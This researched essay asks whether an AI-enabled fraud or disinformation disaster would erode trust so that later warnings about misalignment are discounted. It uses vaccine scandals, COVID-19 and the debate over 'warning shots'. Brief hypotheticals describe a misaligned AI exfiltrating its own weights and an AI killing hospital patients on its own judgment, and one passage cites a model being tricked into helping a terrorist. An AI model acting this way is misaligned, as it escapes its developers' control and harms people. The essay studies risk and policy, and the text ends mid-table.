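# Loss of public trust after an AI misuse disaster and the response to later warnings

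## The claim and its steps

People can use AI to cause serious harm, for instance by defrauding millions of bank customers or flooding an election with fabricated recordings. Researchers call this misuse. They use the term misalignment for an AI system pursuing aims that neither its makers nor its users intended. Governments and companies may have to deal with both, and the order could matter. On one view, a large AI-enabled fraud or disinformation disaster would badly damage trust in experts, AI companies and governments, and if evidence of a misaligned system then emerged some years later, people would disbelieve it, divide over it by party, or accept it with indifference.

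Other people expect nearly the opposite, among them the writer of the forum post *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, who hopes that frightening incidents will make the public take the danger seriously. As of December 2026 no misuse disaster on the imagined scale has happened, so neither side can point to the thing itself. What exists is a set of roughly similar episodes in other fields (vaccine scandals, COVID-19, the 2008 financial crisis) in which one shock preceded a second call for action. Such an episode seldom bears on the whole claim. Usually it is evidence about one link, so it helps to take the claim apart:

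1. A misuse event occurs: people using AI as a tool cause serious harm.
2. Trust falls in the parties whom the public blames, such as the company whose model the criminals used.
3. Distrust spreads to people who were not at fault, including those who give warnings about AI.
4. The distrust lasts until the next warning comes.
5. Someone warns of misalignment, on good evidence, and the public or the government discounts the warning.
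6. Decisions turn out worse than they would have been without the first disaster.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the whole sequence is less likely than any single step. If each of steps 2 to 6 has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier steps, the full sequence has about a 33% chance once the disaster occurs.

The last step also implies a comparison with how governments treat warnings when there has been no scandal. They ignore many of those too, so a neglected warning after a misuse event proves little on its own. The warning also has to be sound, because a public that discounts a bad warning has made no mistake. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) stress in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* that low trust is sometimes warranted.

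The early steps of the claim have some support. The forum post *Trust is gone AI safety needs individuals* suggests that blame might spread because, after a disaster, people overestimate how much the authorities knew beforehand and conclude that they were either stupid or acting badly on purpose. But trust does not always fall. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic* (Devine, Gaskell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed a dozen early studies and found that trust in political authorities rose in many countries after the first outbreaks, although Spaniards who had the virus, or saw it in someone close to them, trusted politicians less.

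Devine and colleagues cite evidence that the Spanish flu lowered social trust, meaning trust in other people generally, for at least a generation. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) offers nuclear power as another example: opposition rose after an accident, and public sentiment took more than forty years to recover. Distrust can evidently last, but in the nuclear case people kept opposing the technology, which is not the same as ignoring warnings about it.

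### Misuse, misalignment and trust

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, write for Google DeepMind about AI that would match highly skilled people across a wide range of tasks. They sort its dangers partly by who intends the harm. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs the system to do harm that the developer did not want. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, make much the same distinction and list large-scale disinformation campaigns under misuse. Their definition of misalignment is broader and covers a system that pursues goals different from what people intended, even if it does not knowingly cause harm.

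A real event may involve both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The distinction still matters a good deal for judging the claim. A wave of AI-enabled fraud is evidence that criminals are dangerous and perhaps that a company's safeguards were poor. It doesn't settle whether AI systems will develop aims of their own, so it doesn't refute anyone who had said they might.

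In this claim, trust means being willing to rely on someone because you expect them to be competent, honest and well-meaning. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition, which adds that trusting people means accepting that they could let you down.

People can think someone is competent without thinking they are honest or caring. Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people in 2022 and 2023 and measured how competent, benevolent, honest and open to feedback they thought scientists were. About 78% thought scientists were qualified to do high-impact research, but only 57% thought most scientists were honest and 56% thought most were concerned about people's well-being. An AI scandal could easily ruin a company's reputation for caring about people but leave its reputation for competence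 intact, because the model worked.

### How a warning can fail

The simplest failure is disbelief. People hear that a system has misbehaved and conclude that it hasn't, or that the report is exaggerated.

A factual question becomes politicized when people's beliefs about it come to depend on their party or political camp. Here, that would mean people's politics predicts whether they accept the warning. This may not happen. Cologna and colleagues found no credible link between left–right position and trust in scientists in 41 of the countries they studied, and they suspect that political leaders' attitudes explain the differences between countries better than ordinary people's ideology does. If they are right, a misuse event would politicize AI warnings mainly where politicians chose to make an issue of them.

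Fatalism is the belief that a danger is real but nothing can be done about it. A poll that measures only worry can't distinguish fatalists from other worried people. Dryhurst, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Risk perceptions of COVID-19 around the world*, avoided this problem by asking separately how dangerous people thought the virus was and whether they thought their own and their country's actions made a difference. In their survey, fatalists would rate the danger as high and the effect of both kinds of action as low. More evidence of the danger would not help these people, because they already believe in it.

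The cry-wolf effect is a weaker response to a warning because earlier warnings proved false. It requires a record of false alarms, which a misuse event does not supply, though people sometimes use the phrase for any loss of credibility. If anything, a fraud disaster would vindicate those who had predicted fraud. The effect could still operate alongside the six steps if experts had also spent years predicting disasters that never came. The number of false alarms does not by itself determine how much they reduce trust. Freel and colleagues had 364 people work with an image classifier that wrongly flagged at most one harmless picture in fourteen, and found that people's trust in it depended on when the error came and how serious it was. This was trust in a machine over about 15 minutes, so the result is at best a hint. Researchers have measured cry-wolf effects more directly with tornado warnings.

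### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how distrust can leave a warning with little or no effect on what people believe. The numbers that follow are illustrative and don't come from a survey.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 2% chance that some AI system is dangerously misaligned, and a source she trusts then warns that it is. She thinks this source would give the warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it were not. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 20, and the source would warn in 18 of those. The danger would be absent in the other 980, and the source would still warn in 49. So 18 of the 67 warnings would be correct, and hearing one should raise her belief from 2% to about 27%.

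Now suppose that after a misuse disaster, she thinks the source would warn 60% of the time even when there is no danger, perhaps to win funding or to get a rival regulated. There are still 18 correct warnings, but there are now 588 false ones, so a warning raises her belief in the danger to only about 3%.

The same calculation in odds is shorter:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

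The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, for the trusted source and 0.90 ÷ 0.60, or 1.5, for the distrusted one. At a ratio of 1, the warning carries no information. Below 1, it makes the listener think the danger is less likely, because they believe the source is more likely to raise the alarm when nothing is wrong than when there is a real danger.

Two people who start at 2% and hear the same warning can thus end at 27% and 3% because they view the speaker differently. If those views follow party lines, the result is politicization, even if neither person reasoned badly. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) describes a formal model in which people give less weight to evidence from those whose beliefs are far from their own, so existing disagreement makes new evidence less able to resolve it.

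*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* makes the Bayesian argument that facts about a speaker are often evidence about whether the message is true. Discounting a warning because of its source is therefore not irrational as such, but the jump from 5% to 60% deserves scrutiny. If a company hid what it knew about the fraud, its customers have a reason to revise their view of that company, but much less reason to revise their view of a university researcher who had nothing to do with it. The claim therefore depends heavily on step 3, because the distrust has to reach people about whom the disaster revealed almost nothing.

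The arithmetic has two limits. The first is that distrust of the source doesn't weaken evidence people see for themselves. Suppose the listener who ended at 3% watches an AI agent on her own computer do something alarming, and judges this 18 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. Her belief rises to about 36%, whatever she thinks of the AI companies. How often this will help is uncertain. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that much of the early evidence of misbehaving AI came from contrived laboratory tests. Most people can learn of such tests only from someone else's report. A disinformation disaster might also teach people to doubt recordings, which would leave less evidence that they accept as firsthand.

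The other limit is that people give more weight to an admission against the speaker's own interest. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) tested this with 145 British participants, who read short dialogues about government policies in an imaginary country. One character reported what a source had said about a policy, and participants judged how far the other character should believe it. They found a claim more persuasive when it went against the side the source normally supported. The experiment kept only attentive readers and left out real parties, so the effect may well be weaker in real political disputes.

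The same logic applies to a company that warns about its own product. A listener might think the company would admit a real danger only 30% of the time, but would announce a nonexistent one perhaps 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 30, and the warning raises the probability she gives the danger from 2% to about 38%, more than the trusted source's warning did. This holds only if she thinks the warning hurts the company. The blog post *The rhetoric of ruin* (2026) calls talk of existential risk "a powerful marketing tool" that makes AI seem important and unstoppable. A listener who agrees will treat the warning as advertising.

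### Distrust of conduct and distrust of testimony

So far the argument has assumed that the disaster changes only how much the listener trusts what the speaker says. It might also change what she thinks of the speaker's behaviour. A company that let criminals run a vast fraud on its systems looks careless, and a careless company is more likely to build something it cannot control. She may therefore trust the company's warnings less but already be more afraid before hearing them.

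The two effects can cancel. With the distrusted source's ratio of 1.5, a listener who starts at 10% instead of 2% ends at about 14%. One who starts at 20% ends at about 27%, the same level she would have reached after hearing the trusted source if there had been no disaster. Whether a misuse event leaves people less concerned about misalignment therefore depends on both how much it raises their general suspicion of AI and how much it lowers the credit they give to warnings.

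Surveys on other risks fit the distinction fairly well. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* argues that when other people control a hazard, we judge whether it is manageable partly by how much we trust them. Dryhurst and colleagues surveyed 6,991 people in ten countries in the spring of 2020. They asked about trust in politicians' ability to deal with the pandemic, which is trust in conduct, and people with more of it saw slightly less danger (a regression coefficient of −0.06). People with more trust in scientists and medical staff, who were doing much of the warning, saw slightly more danger (0.08 and 0.09). In a survey about nanotechnology, *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders*, the members of the public who trusted scientists most instead saw the least risk. A plausible explanation is that scientists communicated the risk in the pandemic, whereas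 in nanotechnology they also developed the technology. AI researchers often both develop the technology and communicate its risks.

These are correlations, and small ones in the COVID-19 survey. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, warns that most research in the field consists of surveys that reveal little about cause, and that the importance of trust varies from hazard to hazard. The same caution applies to the closest evidence on AI, a 2023 survey of Americans analysed in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). People who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI, which suggests that a disaster that discredited the companies might increase support for restrictions. But people who trusted the government more were more inclined to support them. A disaster that discredited both would push support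 in opposite directions, and the survey does not show which effect would be stronger.

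## What AI-risk writers expect a disaster to do

People who write about AI risk have argued for years over whether a disaster would help their cause. They use the term "warning shot" for a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt action against a larger danger. Most of this debate has taken place in forum posts, and nearly all of it relies on analogy, so a writer's conclusion depends heavily on which precedent they pick.

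Sputnik is a popular analogy for an AI warning shot. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, had wanted a National Science Foundation with a starting budget of $33.5 million, but Congress gave it $3.5 million in its first full year. Within a year of the Soviet Union launching its satellite in October 1957, Congress had passed a law that put large sums into education, and by 1959 the foundation's budget had tripled from its level before the launch. Americans already knew about Soviet bombs and missiles, but the satellite made them take that knowledge seriously. It also made the United States race harder, and most people hoping for an AI warning shot want the opposite. Chernobyl fits their hopes better because it was followed by stricter nuclear safety standards.

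The pseudonymous forum user lc (2022) makes the fullest optimistic case in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, by comparing an AI disaster to the partial meltdown of an American reactor at Three Mile Island in 1979. lc points out that the accident did not conclusively kill anyone, yet the regulation that followed made new American reactors too expensive to build. COVID-19 killed millions but led to much less change. lc attributes the difference to blame, since most people saw the pandemic as a natural event, whereas a company can be held responsible for a reactor accident. Google and Facebook are already unpopular, so lc expects politicians to compete to punish either company if its AI caused a disaster.

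Of the six steps, lc expects step 2 to happen and to be useful, because anger at the company produces the restrictions. But lc is thinking of a disaster that an AI company causes itself. In a misuse event, the public can also blame the criminals, the bank that allowed the transfer or the platform that spread the recording, and the AI company may receive little of the blame.

Readers of the post raised other differences. A country can prevent meltdowns on its own soil by regulating its own reactors, which doesn't work for pandemics and may not work for AI. Voters also notice public spending more than they notice growth that never happens. lc accepted this as a better explanation than the original one. Another reader pointed out that the regulation restricted civilian power but mostly spared nuclear weapons. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that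 campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, thought a warning shot could as easily shorten the time to dangerous AI as lengthen it. He also worried that people would take the disaster they had just seen for the real risk and dismiss the others. That seems especially likely after a misuse event, since a country that has just lost billions to AI-enabled fraud has an obvious reason to see fraud as the real risk from AI.

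### The argument from COVID-19

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Nate Soares of MIRI, writing as So8res (2022), treats the pandemic as a practice run that governments failed because they didn't ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more transmissible or more lethal in order to study them. A ban should have been easy after a pandemic, since few researchers want to do this work, governments often pay for it, and no large industry depends on it. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument for expecting catastrophe is more abstract, so Soares doesn't expect governments to do better with AI.

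This argument concerns step 6, and it is a problem for the claim about trust. Soares does not say that officials ignored the biosecurity experts because a scandal had discredited them. If governments neglect good warnings even without such a scandal, losing trust after a misuse disaster would make little difference to how they treat later warnings.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that governments can be good at one task and bad at an easier one, so COVID-19 is only one example. He put the chance of sane government behaviour at perhaps 10%. Others cited the slow spread of nuclear weapons, the destruction of most chemical weapons and the phase-out of ozone-damaging gases as successes. But Kaj Sotala, another commenter, recalled a pattern from research by Anders Sandberg, that things are easy to ban when nobody much wants them. The atomic bomb is an even worse precedent, because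 Western governments listened to the physicists who warned that it was possible and then hurried to build it.

People with policy experience objected instead that Soares had expected results too soon. Campaigners often allow six to ten years for a major law. An eight-year campaign costing about $100 million helped win the American law that lets Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, negotiate drug prices. Congress did drop about $30 billion of pandemic preparedness money from a spending bill, but hardly anyone had organised voters to defend it. This is a good reason not to read much into two years of failure, though it is less reassuring if dangerous AI arrives in under ten years.

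Soares's test case, gain-of-function research, has also changed since. The United States paused funding for some of this research in 2014 but later let the pause lapse, and a 2021 Senate bill to make it permanent stalled. But The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes a crackdown being prepared under President Trump, and links the virologists' defeat to their own failures, after expert institutions had dismissed talk of a laboratory leak as a conspiracy theory. If that is right, distrust of experts helped bring about the restriction, because the discredited experts were the ones doing the risky work. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, grants that Washington seemed inclined to stop funding the research, but adds that little had changed worldwide and that politicization may have made the problem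 harder to solve.

Writers disagreed partly about who the warning was for. The AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah said they had mainly hoped a warning shot would change AI companies. Thomas Larsen, who shared that hope, roughly estimated that after a warning shot there was an 80% chance that developers would become more cautious and move substantial resources into preventing misalignment, and a 70% chance that this would be enough, or 56% overall. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 50% chance that the people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, 35% that they would have the influence to carry it out, and 5% that the plan would turn a doomed future into a good one, or about 0.9% overall.

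The sixty-fold gap between the two estimates is striking, even though they measure slightly different things and both men called their figures rough. Neither included a separate factor for public trust. Trust would presumably affect Lifland's 35%, so a scandal that halved the influence of people who warn about AI would halve his answer.

### A disaster as a reason to speed up

The supplement to the book argues that people may draw the wrong lesson from a disaster even if they still believe warnings, because an AI system weak enough to cause a survivable disaster is very different from a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). Its example is a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could respond that the real danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must be allowed to build better defences quickly. If the terrorist had to trick the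 model into helping, the companies could say that a smarter model would have noticed. A similar response to a disaster involving AI fraud is easy to imagine, since banks would want better AI to detect the next attack.

The authors allow that this may be too cynical. A small disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if officials who already wanted a ban were ready to use the opportunity, as some American officials used the September 11 attacks to pursue a war in Iraq they had already wanted.

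Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a related conclusion from a formal model of two rivals racing to deploy a very powerful AI system. Whoever deploys first is the leader. Their expected payoffs are:

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of a safe system, S is the follower's share of that value, π is the probability that the system is safe, D is the harm a catastrophe does to each side, and I is the leader's investment. A catastrophe hits both rivals whichever of them caused it, so (1 − π)D is the same in both lines and cancels when a rival compares leading with following. Leading is therefore better whenever V is greater than I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π).

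As an invented example, suppose V is 5, I is 1, D is 20 and π is 80%, and the follower gains nothing. Leading is then worth −1 and following −4, so a rival deploys even though it expects a loss. If a warning shot convinces both sides that a catastrophe would be twice as bad, leading is worth −5 and following −8, and the advantage of going first is still 3.

The race can get worse if each side thinks it is the more careful one. If one side puts its own chance of building a safe system at 80% and the other's at 70%, doubling D raises the advantage of leading from 5 to 7. Tan concludes that a warning shot by itself leaves the race unchanged or speeds it up.

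That conclusion follows from the model's assumptions, but it depends heavily on two of them. The first is that a warning shot changes beliefs about D. It might instead change beliefs about π, which doesn't cancel out. In the first example, a rival would stop if it came to believe the chance of a safe system was below 20%, though one incident would have to be very alarming to lower that estimate from 80%. The second assumption is that the race is already under way, so holding back doesn't prevent the catastrophe. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can last if the harm from misalignment would exceed the first mover's gain. In that case, an early warning could do some good.

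Even in Tan's model, a warning shot works if it leads governments to change the payoffs. They could require a developer to put down a deposit that it loses if it deploys a system without a safety certificate, or require the winner to share its gains. The full deposit would be twice the cost of global ruin, which Tan accepts is impossible, but a smaller one still helps. The model doesn't include the public or trust, so it applies only to step 6. But its remedies would depend on trust, because voters and rival governments would have to accept the authority that holds the deposit and certifies the systems.

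### Eight conditions, applied to fraud and disinformation

In 2026 some advocates of a halt to frontier AI drew up eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to produce effective action against superintelligence. They graded AI-assisted pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on infrastructure against these conditions, but did not grade fraud or disinformation. They thought it quite plausible that no warning shot would bring an adequate response. The grades below are a new application of their conditions, based on judgement, not measurement. The fraud case is an operation that uses cloned voices and AI agents to rob millions of bank customers. The disinformation case is a set of fabricated recordings that appears to decide a national election.

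| Condition | What it requires | Mass fraud | Election disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | It could plausibly happen | Pass | Uncertain |
| Timely | There is still time to act afterwards | Pass | Pass |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Uncertain | Pass |
| Sudden | The harm comes in a short period | Uncertain | Pass |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to change their minds | Uncertain | Uncertain |
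| Attributed to AI | People think AI caused it | Pass | Uncertain |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Fail | Uncertain |
| Response ready | A suitable policy already has advocates | Fail | Fail |

Fraud is more likely than a swung election because it is profitable, and criminals would only need to do what they already do on a larger scale. Fabricated recordings are easy to make, but swinging an election with them is hard. Neither disaster requires AI much more powerful than today's, so both could happen early enough to leave time for a response.

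Whether fraud makes a strong impression depends on how it disrupts daily life. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline did no physical damage, but it led to fuel shortages and panic buying in the south-eastern United States, and the White House got involved. A fraud that closed the banks for a week would be remembered like the pipeline attack, but probably not one that caused the same losses over two years and left its victims privately embarrassed. Election disinformation would make a stronger impression and seem more sudden, because an election has a date and a loser. People have predicted both kinds of disaster for years, so only their scale would be surprising.

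AI's role would be harder to establish in a disinformation disaster than in a fraud disaster. Fraud victims have no reason to deny that a machine imitated their daughter's voice. But voters who liked the message of a fake recording have a reason to deny that it was fake, and the winning candidate has a stronger one. The disinformation could also discredit evidence about the disaster.

Fraud and disinformation both do worst on the last two conditions. The natural response to fraud is to buy AI that detects it. In 2025, after attackers used its Claude model to run a hacking campaign, Anthropic similarly argued that the same abilities were crucial for defence. Disinformation might make people angry at AI companies, but the readily available policies are labels on synthetic media and duties for platforms. For fraud, they are identity checks and compensation from banks. None of these policies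 restrains a misaligned system. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build what they call an off switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand. They say that how to learn the right lessons from an AI emergency still needs research.

The eight conditions judge one event at a time. None of them asks whether people will still believe those who explain the next one.

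### Whether people would recognise a warning

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, objects to waiting for disasters to serve as warnings in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025). She finds the hope callous and thinks it rests on a misunderstanding of how people learn. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has decided that this minimises suffering and cost. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. A family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on another explanation, and some don't believe the investigators. When something similar happens again, people worry less because they have heard it before.

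This describes step 5, and it requires no earlier misuse disaster. Elmore proposes teaching people in advance what such an event would mean. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt agreed with much of this but said she had attacked a weak version of the idea. Another commenter preferred to speak of windows of opportunity, and suggested keeping policy proposals ready and being careful with claims that use up credibility. The comments also include an older argument by the essayist Gwern that people can always take a near miss as proof that the danger was overblown, since by definition nothing terrible happened.

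Other writers doubt that a divided public can still recognize the same event as a warning. Political groups get their news from different places, so one group can dismiss an event that alarms another. AI also improves so often that a large advance looks routine. And people fear different things. Concerns at a London protest in early 2026 ranged from human extinction to the loss of human creativity, whereas Americans in 1957 had one rival to worry about. Only the first of these points is about trust, and it presupposes existing distrust of experts, so a misuse disaster would at most make that distrust worse.

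Very few writers expect a disaster to act mainly through loss of trust, and those who do usually mean trust in the technology. A 2025 commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) uses the precedent of nuclear power, which more than half of Americans wanted to expand in the early 1970s, before Three Mile Island. The version in Just Security says that a single large AI disaster could undermine public trust in the same way, and raises the concern that American innovation would stall. The journalist Victor Tangermann, citing coverage in The Economist, reports that AI company heads also fear a Chernobyl-style event that turns the public against their product. This loss of trust in the technology is step 2, and people who want AI development to slow down would welcome it.

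Writers in this debate almost never discuss step 3, in which distrust reaches the people giving the warnings. The closest example is a remark by Yudkowsky that a commenter quoted under Elmore's essay. He called it gloomy that after COVID-19, which he described as a synthetic pathogen disaster, "like half of the United States doesn't want to take vaccines anymore".

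## Two vaccine scandals: Pakistan in 2011 and the Philippines in 2017

Vaccination provides some of the best evidence on step 3, the spread of distrust to people who were not at fault. Health workers still need parents' trust long after a scandal, and vaccination records show how many parents still give it. In Pakistan, a foreign spy agency used a vaccination campaign as cover. In the Philippines, a manufacturer disclosed that its new vaccine could harm some of the children who had received it. In both countries, some parents later refused vaccines unrelated to the scandal.

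### The CIA's ruse

In the summer of 2010, the CIA received intelligence that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted proof before raiding a house in a partner country. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) describes how the agency planned to collect DNA from children in the compound and compare it with DNA from bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston.

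The CIA recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired junior health workers without telling them the purpose. In March 2011 they began giving hepatitis B vaccine to children in a poor part of the city, without the health authorities' knowledge. A few weeks later they moved to the rich suburb where bin Laden's compound stood. One nurse reportedly got inside, but it is still unclear whether the team obtained any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian revealed the scheme on 11 July.

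Islamist groups in Pakistan had long campaigned against vaccines. A Taliban leader had told radio listeners that polio vaccination was a plot to make Muslims impotent, and rumours recurred that its real aim was to sterilise girls. The Guardian's story showed that a vaccinator could be working for the CIA. It supported neither claim, but it probably made both easier to believe. The Pakistani Taliban stepped up its campaign, and a fatwa (religious edict) of June 2012 cited Afridi as a reason to suspect polio workers of spying. A campaign of violence against health workers began the following month and killed seventy of them.

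As far as Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann know, the vaccines used in the ruse were safe. The scandal therefore gave parents evidence about the CIA and one doctor, but almost none about polio drops or the roughly 110,000 women whom the government employs to visit homes and vaccinate children.

### How far vaccination fell

Vaccination rates change for many reasons, so a fall after July 2011 would prove little on its own. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann used difference-in-differences, a method that estimates an event's effect by comparing the change in exposed groups with the change in less exposed ones:

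effect = (change in high-exposure districts) − (change in low-exposure districts)

In an invented example, vaccination falls from 40% to 30% in one district and from 50% to 48% in another. The estimated effect is a fall of 8 percentage points (10 minus 2). Anything that lowers vaccination equally in both districts, such as a national shortage, does not affect the estimate.

Exposure depended partly on when a child was born. Most Pakistani children who get a first polio dose get it within three months of birth, so parents of children born in 2010 had usually decided whether to vaccinate before the story broke, while parents of children born after July 2011 decided afterwards. The economists left out children born in the few months between.

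Exposure also depended on where the family lived, because Taliban messages would presumably reach and persuade more people where the movement had sympathisers. To measure this, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann used each district's 2008 vote for a coalition of Islamist parties with close ties to the Taliban. In simplified form, they estimated:

vaccinated = β × (born after July 2011 × Islamist support) + district effect + birth-month effect + age effect + other controls

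β shows how much further vaccination fell for each standard deviation of extra Islamist support. The data came from a household survey of 18,795 children under two. A child counted as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the dose on a vaccination card, since parents often misremember.

For each standard deviation increase in a district's Islamist support, the share of children with a first polio dose, which averaged 42%, fell by 5.8 percentage points. The shares for measles and for the combined diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine each fell by 5.4 points. Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to those at the 10th. These are percentages of the vaccination rate, not percentage points. Because the method compares districts, it cannot measure how far vaccination fell in Pakistan as a whole.

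In the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, vaccination rates looked much the same before and after the story. People there could also read about the ruse, since mainstream Pakistani media covered it well. The news by itself seems to have done little damage where few people were inclined to believe the Taliban.

The fall was larger for girls. Per standard deviation, the share of children who received the first polio dose fell by 4.5 percentage points among boys and 7.3 among girls. The gap was similar for the combined vaccine, but smaller and not statistically significant for measles. This fits the rumour about sterilising girls and is hard to explain otherwise, since vaccinators had no reason to start skipping girls.

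Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann tested several other explanations. They found no sign that high-support districts were already falling behind among children born too early to be affected. Controlling for local violence made almost no difference to the estimates, and controlling for mothers' schooling reduced the polio estimate to 4.4 points, which was still statistically significant. Official records of the number and size of polio drives do not suggest that vaccinators stopped visiting hostile areas. The sample ends when the killings began, and it excludes the tribal areas, where the violence was worst.

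Distrust extended beyond vaccines. In high-support districts, parents of sick children became less likely to consult a hospital, clinic or government health worker, by 6 percentage points per standard deviation of support, and more mothers gave birth with a traditional attendant. Polio cases also rose, by about 0.8 per district a year for each standard deviation, compared with an average of 0.9. The polio estimate is weaker than the others because it uses only four years of data and treats all of 2011 as after the disclosure.

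### How long it lasted in Pakistan

The effect was strongest for children born in the year after the story and weaker for those born after mid-2012. Around that time, vaccinators began enlisting local religious leaders and carrying books and videos of religious rulings in favour of vaccines. The timing suggests that this helped, although Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann don't claim to have shown it. They contrast Pakistan with research on older medical abuses where distrust lasted for generations, such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

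Despite this improvement, Pakistani confidence in vaccines fell between 2015 and 2019, according to estimates in *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* (de Figueiredo, Simas and colleagues, 2020), which combined 290 surveys from 149 countries. The paper mentions new waves of misinformation about the polio vaccine during those years. For step 4, this suggests that distrust may fade fairly quickly when people work to reverse it, but that opponents can revive it.

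### Dengvaxia

Dengue, a viral infection spread by mosquitoes, is common in the Philippines. In April 2016 the government of Benigno Aquino began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, the first dengue vaccine approved anywhere. Rodrigo Duterte, who succeeded Aquino that summer, continued the programme. In November 2017 the manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, announced that the vaccine could increase the risk of severe dengue in people who had never had the virus. By then more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose.

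Most of these children were probably not in the group at risk. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* cites an estimate that 80% to 85% of the children in the programme's target group had already had dengue. If so, between about 125,000 and 165,000 of the vaccinated children had not, and the vaccine may have made dengue more dangerous for them. But a doctor treating a vaccinated child for severe dengue could not conclude from the illness alone that the vaccine was responsible. The vaccine gave only partial protection even to children who had already had dengue, so some of them would have fallen ill anyway. The public and the media still widely blamed the vaccine.

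The political fight had started long before Sanofi's announcement. According to a timeline by the paediatrician Anna Ong-Lim, the lower house of Congress began investigating the vaccine purchase in October 2016, and the Senate followed in December. After the announcement, between 4 and 14 December 2017, the Justice Department ordered an investigation, the drug regulator suspended sales, the health department asked for a refund of 3.5 billion pesos, both houses of Congress reopened their inquiries, and Aquino appeared before the Senate.

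In January 2018 the Public Attorney's Office, a government legal service, autopsied five vaccinated children. An expert panel reported in February that it had found no direct link between the deaths and the vaccine, but the office still sued former health officials. *Measles nation*, an editorial in the newspaper Inquirer, blames the head of the office, Persida Acosta, for a panic in which parents hid their children from health workers offering free vaccines.

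Reñosa, Wachinger and colleagues (2022), in *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery*, interviewed 19 people who had helped run or advise on Philippine vaccination policy. One of them called the affair a "political circus". A Facebook post describing Dengvaxia as genocide against Filipino children had gone viral, and an autopsy had been televised. The interviewees recalled that the public wanted to hear from someone with medical training, but health department doctors who had worked on the programme often could not speak because of the legal investigations.

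The six steps do not cover this way for a warning to fail, in which the people best able to explain the evidence may have to keep quiet. It could easily happen after an AI disaster. Lawyers for a company facing lawsuits over fraud would probably not want its researchers to speak freely about other dangers in its models.

Parents were also angry with teachers, because the children had received their doses through schools. In January 2018 some parents in Zamboanga refused deworming treatment for their children. Heidi Larson, who directs the Vaccine Confidence Project at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), told the magazine Asian Scientist that this was a sign of wider distrust in the health department.

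### Did confidence collapse?

The best-known measurement comes from *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2018), which compared a 2015 survey of Filipinos with a 2018 survey of 1,500 people. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% to 32%. Many had moved from strong agreement to ordinary agreement, so the fall overstates how many turned against vaccines. ABS-CBN's *What you need to know about the measles outbreak in the Philippines* gives a smaller fall, apparently because it counts everyone who agreed. By that measure, close to 100% of Filipinos believed in 2015 that vaccines are important, safe and effective, and between 60% and 80% did in 2018. The table shows both measures. It repeats that single 2018 range for all three statements, and takes the other figures for any agreement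 from the Vaccine Confidence Project's *The Philippines*.

| Statement | Answer counted | 2015 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are important | Strongly agree | 93% | 32% | no figure |
| Vaccines are safe | Strongly agree | 82% | 21% | no figure |
| Vaccines are effective | Strongly agree | 82% | 22% | no figure |
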